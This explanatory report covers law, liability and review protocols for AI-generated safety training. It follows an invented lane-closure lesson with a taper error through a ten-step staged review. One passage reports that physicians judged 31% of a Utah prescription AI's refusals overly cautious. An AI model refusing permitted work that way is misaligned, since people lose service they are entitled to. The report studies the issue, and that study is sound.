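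An instructor's approval doesn't change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. In draft guidelines, the European Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on a system's purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk label simply by requiring it. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow tasks, such as looking for inconsistencies in grades a teacher has already given, if the system doesn't profile people. The exemption doesn't cover software that recommends the grade. The draft treats a tutor and a grader that work together as one product as a single system. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, so some of these boundaries may still change.

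The act's strictest rules apply to systems intended for certain listed purposes, and explaining things to trainees is not one of them. The rules may therefore cover a tool that unfairly fails an apprentice electrician but not one that teaches the apprentice a dangerous procedure, which is odd from a safety point of view.

Some lighter duties apply in any case. Employers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, although the July changes make clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Instructors who review generated lessons therefore have some claim to training, but not to any set amount. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are AI. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The mark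 could help employers identify AI-drafted lessons, if it survives copying into a slide deck.

### Advice without legal force

In the US, the most relevant general advice is the voluntary Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in July 2024. SafetyNow, which sells safety training, summarizes the parts that matter to trainers. NIST recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, testing in conditions similar to actual use, and verifying the documents that a RAG system draws on. It also warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests.

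Few of the tests of assistants that answer from manuals would meet this standard, because they mostly measured retrieval or used artificial questions. To follow NIST's advice, an agency would collect questions from real trainees, in their own words, and have someone check the answers and citations against the manual. SafetyNow goes further than NIST's advice on sources and suggests planting errors in drafts to see whether the normal review catches them. This is the only recommendation here that directly tests the reviewer, but it comes from a vendor's web page and has no legal force.

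Guidance from the industries' own authorities is less specific. Utah's 2025 policy for its transportation staff leaves employees accountable for work they do with AI. The EU's aviation safety agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, but it covers the assurance of AI systems used in aviation, not how to check lessons.

A voluntary American standard, ANSI/ASSP Z490.1, sets out good practice for safety training in general. The American Society of Safety Professionals asked the Federal Railroad Administration to make it part of the new rail rule, but the agency declined because occupational health and safety programs fall outside that rule.

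### Whether existing law is enough

Defenders of existing law can point out that it already covers generated content. Employers must train workers properly, whichever tool produced the lesson, and regulators can act without waiting for an AI statute, as FDA did with Purolea. Rules about AI also become outdated quickly, and a special procedure for generated lessons would give employers a reason to hide how they wrote them. A worker who learns the wrong figure for a taper from a colleague's slides is in as much danger as one who learns it from a chatbot. Requiring workers to show they can do the task protects both, provided the assessor works from the right figure.

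Critics can reply that these laws assume lessons take a long time to write. When an experienced instructor needed weeks to write a course, the number of courses was limited and someone who knew the work had usually thought about every page. A language model removes both safeguards, and the law doesn't require anything in their place. The rules fit a model's live answers even less well, because a railroad can't give them to the regulator on request, as it can with lesson plans, unless someone saved them.

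The critics are right that existing law does little to make anyone look for errors before an accident, though it is fairly good at identifying who is responsible afterward. This doesn't make a strong case for a separate law on AI training tools. Adding to the training rules a duty to record who checked safety-critical content, and against which edition of the source, would close part of the gap for both human-written and AI-generated lessons. Keeping these records would take small employers time, and they objected strongly to paperwork during the rail rulemaking. The records also wouldn't show that the checking works.

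### Who answers for an error that everyone approved

Suppose a vendor sells the lane-closure module with the 330-foot taper, a road contractor's safety manager accepts it, and an instructor approves it. A crew then builds the short taper, and a car hits a worker.

OSHA would hold the contractor responsible first, because the employer has the duty to train. A vendor's certificate may help show that the contractor acted in good faith, but it doesn't transfer the duty. The rail rules extend responsibility to any training school or contractor that performs a duty under them. Individuals can be fined only for willful violations, so a rail instructor who made an honest mistake would be unlikely to be fined.

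In most US states, an injured worker receives workers' compensation without having to prove fault, but can't sue the employer for negligence. The worker's lawyer would therefore consider suing the training vendor, but American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Training content is more like a chart when crews apply it directly, as with a table of taper lengths, than when it explains why tapers matter.

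Europe will soon make a similar distinction. A 2024 directive on product liability extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Under the directive, an injured worker might therefore have a claim against the maker of a chatbot that gave the wrong length, but not against the seller of a PDF with the same mistake.

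Under the EU AI Act, an employer takes on the duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a vendor's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A company that buys a question-answering assistant and uses it to grade apprentices' exams could take on those duties without realizing it.

When several parties can be liable, much depends on what each agreed to check. The vendor may have promised only a well-written course, the safety manager may have confirmed that it covered the required topics, and the instructor may have approved it as a teaching plan. All three could have done what they agreed to do without anyone checking the 330-foot figure against the manual. If their contracts and sign-off forms don't assign that check to anyone, a court may have to decide after the crash whose job it was.

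## Building a review protocol, from first trial to routine use

An agency can decide before any crash who checks the 330-foot figure against the manual. It also has to decide how much else that person can check, because checking every sentence thoroughly would use up much of the time the model saves. Agencies can divide the work in four main ways. Few published workflows report test results, and none of those tests involved maintenance crews.

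### Four ways to divide the checking

The most cautious approach is for an expert to review every item before release, which works best for a small amount of stable material. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a first-year economics course at a UK university that suited this approach well. For half of the course, a model generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions, and a tutor checked them against the slides and readings before students saw them. The tutor estimated that producing and checking a week's material took about 30 minutes. Playing a ten-minute podcast once would have taken a third of that time.

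Marks below 60% became less common in the half of the course with these materials and more common in the other half, a difference of 24.7 percentage points. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the study can't show how much the checking contributed. The main weakness of reviewing everything is that a model can easily write ten times as many lessons, but the tutor has no more time to check them. Dang and Nguyen warn that a "verified" label can keep reassuring students after the checking has become cursory.

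A second approach is to show trainees only the source text for critical steps, so nobody has to check a model's wording. This suits short procedures that make sense on their own. *Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a medical chatbot that extracts passages from clinical guidelines, and reports one major omission in 39 evaluations of its responses. Thirty-nine evaluations are too few to estimate the rate well, but the omission illustrates the approach's main weakness, that an exact quotation can still be incomplete.

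A third approach is for the agency to sort content into risk tiers by how much harm an error could do. Reviewers check the most dangerous material in full and only sample the rest. Daly and Naber (2026) propose a related "progressive content authority model" in *Content Readiness for Mission Readiness*, a paper presented at the modeling and simulation conference MODSIM. The model separates training material that people have fully triaged from material they have only partly reviewed, and Daly and Naber recommend concentrating human attention where mistakes have serious consequences. If weak material is already in the system, they suggest labeling output based on it as supplemental rather than authoritative. They report no test of the model, and a label alone seems too weak for critical steps, because a trainee with only a "supplemental" answer may well use it.

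Tiers suit large collections in which few items are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier calculation are critical and contain two of the 20 errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer with 92 hours can spend five and a half minutes on every answer and find two thirds of the errors, which leaves an average of 0.67 critical errors. If the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each critical answer and just under four on each of the others, the average falls to 0.04. The total number of escaped errors rises from 6.7 to 8.3, but nearly all of them are in the less dangerous answers. The model is too optimistic about long checks, but the comparison still clearly favors unequal effort.

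The main weakness of tiers is that people can put content in the wrong one. If ten of the 100 critical answers are put with the others, reviewers miss about three times as many critical errors. Sampling makes this worse, because reviewers may never read a misplaced answer.

The fourth approach relies on instructors and practical tests to catch the remaining errors. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes Aila, a lesson-planning tool designed so that AI content reaches pupils only through a teacher. Its developers expect teachers to review each lesson before and after downloading it, but that doesn't ensure that they do. The approach works best for physical skills, if the examiner measures the result against the manual. Its main weakness is that it finds errors only after somebody has learned them, and only in situations that the test includes.

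The protocol below combines four measures. An item's tier determines how much review it gets, and experts check all critical material prepared in advance. The live assistant answers critical questions using only approved text. Practical tests remain as a later safeguard.

### POSED and other published workflows

Review often begins with a polished draft. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Faculty Governance by Design*, argue that this is too late, because a finished-looking lesson draws attention to its presentation and away from gaps in its content. Their system, POSED (Plan, Outline, Sources, Evaluation, Draft), pauses at five checkpoints and continues only when the instructor approves or changes the work so far:

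1. The plan, where the instructor selects learning objectives and topics and adds missing ones.
2. A description of the instructor's teaching style.
3. The outline, with the order of the slides and the key points for each.
4. The sources that the draft may draw on.
5. The slides and speaker notes, once an AI reviewer has scored them above 85 out of 100.

Instructors can catch omissions with little effort by reviewing the plan before the model writes the training content. If the list of topics includes "calculate the taper length" but not "choose the right speed", the instructor can add it.

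POSED would need two changes for safety-critical work. It searches the web for possible sources and then asks the instructor to approve them, so another city's taper sheet could be included by mistake. An agency should instead start from its own list of current documents. The agency should also hide the AI reviewer's score until the instructor has read the draft, because a score of 90 may look like an approval.

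Ma and Wang tested POSED on two lectures by one instructor. They estimate that the instructor's work fell from 10–20 hours per lecture to about two, with less than $1.50 in model costs. They did not count the errors in the drafts or how many the instructor caught, so it is unclear whether the two hours reflect efficient review or insufficient review.

In *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) describe a workflow with automated checks, expert approval and a permanent record, which they used to prepare people for a professional exam on AI systems. The automated checks found no invalid references among 268 and scored 95% for accuracy on 20 examples. If that means 19 of the 20 were right, the true rate could be as low as about 75%. Only five of ten chapters met the target for teaching sequence.

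Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't yet fully show that experts approved the content. Three learners studied the material and passed the exam, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare errors. The gap in the records is a useful warning because an agency can easily design an approval step and then not carry it out.

ATD, an association of training professionals, advises reviewers in *The New L&D Bottleneck* (2026) to physically open the manual and check every claim against it. This advice is consistent with the experiments on reviewers, but ATD reports no test of it.

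### The ten steps and their support

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Define permitted uses | Borrowed from established safety practice |
| 2. Control source editions | Borrowed from established safety practice |
| 3. Assign risk tiers | Borrowed from established safety practice |
| 4. Write a source check for each tier | Deciding before seeing the output: supported by experiment in medicine. Listing requirements first: untested |
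| 5. Choose reviewers and protect their time | Experience in the work: supported by experiment in medicine and programming. Reserved hours: untested |
| 6. Record what was checked and by whom | Borrowed from established safety practice |
| 7. Release in stages | Borrowed from established safety practice |
| 8. Set criteria for moving on or back | Planted errors as a measure of detection: supported by experiment. The thresholds: untested |
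| 9. Report errors, withdraw content and reach everyone who saw it | Borrowed from established safety practice. Recall of live answers: untested |
| 10. Review again when a manual or model changes | Borrowed from established safety practice |

"Borrowed" means only that other safety-critical work uses the step, not that anyone has shown it reduces errors in generated lessons. The ten steps as a whole are untested. This section follows the invented lane-closure lesson through each step to show how they fit together. The details of the lesson's release are also invented.

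### Uses, sources and tiers

The agency first writes down what the model may do. A Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions is a good example of narrow limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts the system to renewing existing prescriptions for drugs on an approved list. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass difficult cases to a physician.

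For lane closures, the agency lets the model draft the lesson and quiz, and answer questions about the lesson once it is approved. It doesn't let the model calculate a taper for a real job, because a trainee at the roadside might then use a study aid as an engineering tool and rely on an answer no reviewer had checked. If the agency has too few reviewers for its list of uses, it should shorten the list.

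The second step is to name one person to keep a register of authoritative sources, listing each source's edition, effective date and the area where it applies. For the taper lesson, the entry is the national manual's 11th Edition with Revision 1, or the state's own version where one applies. This person also removes superseded editions and other cities' sheets from the assistant's document collection. Generated lessons also stay out of the collection, or are labeled as derivative, as Daly and Naber suggest.

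Someone who knows the work then assigns a tier to each claim in the lesson. Working claim by claim saves time, because a reviewer doesn't have to give the history of traffic cones the same attention as the taper length. The tier determines the source check, which is the fourth step:

| Tier | Possible result of an error | Example from the lesson | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or serious injury | Taper length, choice of speed, device spacing | List the requirements from the manual before opening the draft, then compare the two in both directions |
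| Operational | Damage, delay or repeated work | Order of the closure paperwork | Compare every claim with the source |
| Background | A confused trainee | Why drivers need room to merge | Read for sense, and trace a random sample to the source |

Every number, step, limit and warning starts in the critical tier, and only a person with experience of the job can lower it. This puts some harmless content in the critical tier, which adds minutes to the review, but rating dangerous content too low could injure somebody.

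### Checking the taper lesson

Before opening the draft, the reviewer uses the manual to calculate a taper length of 660 feet. The draft gives 330 feet. The reviewer rereads the rule, sees that the draft used the rule for shifting tapers instead, and corrects both the lesson and the quiz's answer key.

The reviewer also lists what the lesson should cover, including which taper applies, the formula, the spacing of the cones and the meaning of each symbol. The reviewer writes "speed limit" next to S. The manual also allows measured or anticipated speeds, but this reviewer has worked only on roads where traffic keeps to the limit. The draft mentions only the speed limit too, so it matches the list and the reviewer misses the omission.

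A second person recalculates every number and finds nothing wrong, because 660 feet is correct for 55 mph. That check would have caught an arithmetic error, but the agency needed someone who had worked on faster roads to catch this omission.

The fifth step is to decide who does the check and when. The reviewer should have set tapers on real roads and shouldn't be the person who prompted the model. The agency also has to reserve the hours. If a lesson has 12 critical claims and each takes 20 minutes to check, the reviewer needs four hours, and their manager has to take other work off the schedule. If the reviewer runs out of time, they check the remaining claims another day. Without that rule, reviewers will shorten the check to meet a deadline, and the lesson will look the same as one that had the full four hours.

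In the sixth step, the reviewer records the edition, page and figure behind each critical claim, along with the date, the model version and the two checkers' names. The reviewer also notes what nobody checked. Here, the record would show that the second person verified only the numbers, so a manager would not mistake two signatures for two full reviews. The training office keeps a matching list of who took which version of the lesson.

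A named reviewer may also affect how trainees use the material. Students in Dang and Nguyen's study trusted the label because they knew the tutor from class, and some kept questioning the content. These accounts come from informal interviews, so they are weak evidence that trainees stay alert when material carries a label.

### Choices for live answers

A live assistant needs a different arrangement, because a trainee won't wait four hours for a reply. The agency can hold each answer until an instructor approves it, restrict the assistant to approved answers, have it decline to answer and refer the trainee to a person, or release its answers and review a sample afterwards.

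With enough staff, it is practical to have a person approve each AI answer before it is sent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in five UK schools by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi. Seventeen tutors reviewed 3,617 AI-written messages and approved, edited or replaced each one before a student saw it. They sent 74.4% unchanged, and the students did at least as well as those who had a human tutor alone.

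The tutors later found five factual errors, which the study reports as 0.1% of all the messages. But they checked only the 926 messages they had edited or replaced, not the 2,691 they had sent unchanged, so the count leaves out any mistakes that reached students. The trial therefore shows that tutors can supervise an assistant in real time, but not how many errors they miss.

If the assistant can give only approved answers, reviewers can check them before trainees see them, as with prepared material. The assistant matches the trainee's question to an approved answer and displays it word for word. It can still choose the wrong one, much as the models in the flowchart tests gave real steps that didn't apply, so each answer should begin with the conditions it applies to, such as "for a taper where a lane ends".

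An assistant for trainees should decline questions that have no approved answer. *ClinicBot* (2026) describes a medical assistant that finds the relevant section of a guideline and declines to answer if that section doesn't contain enough evidence. When an assistant for trainees declines, it should also give the name and phone number of someone who can help.

Refusals have drawbacks, which can create pressure to loosen the rules. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians considered 31% of the system's refusals to renew prescriptions to be overly cautious, and that a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. Trainees who get too many refusals may turn to a public chatbot that nobody at the agency monitors.

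Releasing answers and sampling them afterwards is the cheapest choice and the slowest to find a problem. Suppose trainees ask 200 questions a week, including one that comes up once every week and always gets the same wrong answer. An instructor who reads 20 answers at random each week will come across the wrong one after ten weeks on average. If the instructor notices only one third of the errors, finding it takes 30 weeks on average, by which time about 30 people may have learned the wrong answer.

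Reviewing a sample of answers is reasonable for background questions and some operational ones. For critical questions, the assistant should show an approved answer or refuse. An instructor can check operational answers before releasing them during the first stages, then move to sampling if the results are good. Nobody has tested this division with trainees.

With these rules, a trainee who asks how long a taper should be to close a 12-foot lane at 55 mph gets the reviewed answer of 660 feet. A trainee who asks how long to make tomorrow's taper on a particular road gets a refusal and the supervisor's phone number. Because the approved answer comes from the lesson, it also doesn't explain how to choose the speed.

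### Opening the system in stages

Staged release means opening a system to trainees in steps and reducing checks at each step only if the system meets set criteria. Utah's prescription pilot is the closest precedent in these sources. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample.

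Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. An agency's own plan should state the exact percentage so that nobody can read "review" in two ways.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, so it doesn't yet show whether the later phases are safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a suspension. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every case. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah has since approved three more pilots that could eventually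 run without human review.

For training, only instructors should take part in the first stage. They question the assistant, try to make it fail and use the lesson to prepare their classes. *Tutor CoPilot* (2025) offers some support for giving AI help to teachers first. In a randomized trial with more than 700 tutors, students whose tutors had AI assistance were 4 percentage points more likely to master a mathematics topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The trial did not measure safety, however, and the tutors who gain most from such help may also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

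In the second stage, a small group of trainees uses the system under supervision. An instructor checks operational answers before release, and the trainees do no unsupervised work based on the lesson. In the third stage, more trainees use the system, and reviewers check a sample of the background and operational content but always check all critical content.

### Criteria for moving on or back

The agency has to set its criteria before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to bend them. How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor criterion, though an obvious one. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended in the first five months. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate whenever either of two physicians approves it. Adding a second physician can only raise a figure calculated this way. A cautious agency would instead investigate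 every case that either physician questioned.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The objection is sound and applies equally to training content, because a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the system 100% of the time.

A better test combines planted errors with a run of real answers. Suppose an instructor finds 20 of 25 planted errors, a detection rate of 80%. By the sampling formula, the instructor would then have to check 375 real answers and find no serious errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 100 contains one. But with only 25 planted errors, the true detection rate could be as low as about 61%, which would raise the number of answers to about 490. At eight minutes per answer, that takes about 65 hours. A small agency may not have that much time, in which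 case it should stay at the supervised stage or limit the assistant to approved answers.

The full criteria for leaving the instructors-only stage could be:

- reviewers find at least 80% of the planted errors, and at least 80% of the planted omissions when counted separately;
- the required run of answers contains no serious error;
- the training office has rehearsed a recall and reached everyone on a test list.

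Returning a topic to an earlier stage should be much easier than advancing it. A topic goes back one stage if a single serious error gets past review or a backlog leads reviewers to skip checks, and it stays there until somebody finds the cause. Under the draft agreement, the Utah office can end the Doctronic pilot at any time and for any reason, and the head of training needs the same power over the assistant. The thresholds of 80% and one in 100 are illustrations rather than findings, so the agency will have to adjust them.

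In the example, the agency applies the 80% rule only to the total number of errors. Its 25 planted errors are 22 wrong figures and three omissions. The reviewers find 20 of the wrong figures and none of the omissions, so they pass at exactly 80%. After two instructors work through the lesson themselves and see nothing wrong, it moves to 18 supervised trainees.

### The missed error and the recall

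The trainees practice in a yard, where they set out a 660-foot taper for a 55 mph road. The examiner measures it against the manual and passes them all. The exercise has no traffic, so nobody has to choose a speed.

Three weeks later, some of the trainees join a supervised crew on a road with a 55 mph limit. Engineers had measured the traffic there, found that 85% of drivers went 65 mph or slower, and specified a 780-foot taper in the plan. A trainee tells the supervisor that the plan must be wrong because the lesson gives 660 feet. The supervisor knows why the figures differ, has the crew build the longer taper, and asks what the lesson teaches about speed.

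This barrier works because the plan doesn't depend on the lesson. Counting cones would not have exposed the omission, since a 660-foot taper with cones every 55 feet has the expected 13. A plan that left the crew to work out the taper length might not have exposed it either.

The supervisor reports the problem from the site through a form linked from the lesson's first page. The form asks only for the lesson, the problem and a phone number, because a busy supervisor won't fill in a long one. The training office then takes these steps:

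1. It withdraws the lesson and the assistant's approved answer on tapers the same day, before anyone has confirmed the error. A needless withdrawal costs a few days of training.
2. A reviewer confirms the omission in the manual and searches for copies. It is also in the quiz, in one instructor's slides and in a pocket card that a trainee made.
3. The office lists everyone who saw the faulty content. The course records give 18 trainees and two instructors, and the assistant's log adds six other employees who asked about tapers.
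4. It contacts all 26, tells them what was missing, and asks whether they have planned, set or inspected a taper since. One has left for a contractor, so the office calls the contractor too.
5. Inspectors measure any taper still in use that one of the 26 helped to set.
6. Each person works out the taper for a 12-foot lane on a road with a 55 mph limit and traffic at 65. The office closes the recall when all 26 have answered 780 feet, not when it has sent 26 emails.

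The staged release kept the recall small. If the agency had opened the lesson to 200 trainees at once, it would have had to find all of them, and some might already have been setting tapers without a supervisor who knew the rule. The log mattered as much, because without it the office would not have known about the six employees who only asked the assistant.

The office then looks for the cause and finds that the reviewer had listed the symbols in the formula but not every value the manual allows for S. The agency changes the source check so reviewers copy the full definition of each symbol, and it searches its other lessons for formulas with the same gap. It also plants more omissions and begins counting them separately. The lane-closure lesson goes back to the instructors-only stage, and a reviewer who has worked on faster roads checks the new version.

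### When the manual or the model changes

The last step repeats whenever a source changes. The keeper of the register lists the changed sections, and the review records show which claims depend on them. For a change like Revision 1, which left the taper rules alone, a reviewer only has to confirm that those rules are the same and update the edition on the record. If a later edition changes the formula, the office withdraws every lesson that uses it until someone has checked the new version. The office also tells people who took the old course that the rule they learned is no longer correct.

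A new model can change all of a live assistant's answers at once, though it doesn't alter lessons that a reviewer has already approved. Ma and Wang ran the same workflow in August and December 2025 and got noticeably different material, although the topics also differed. The agency should therefore repeat its test questions and planted errors before switching models, and return the live assistant to the instructors-only stage until the new results meet the criteria. The agency can't do this in time if the vendor updates its models without notice, so the contract should require advance warning or let the agency keep the old version while it tests the new one.
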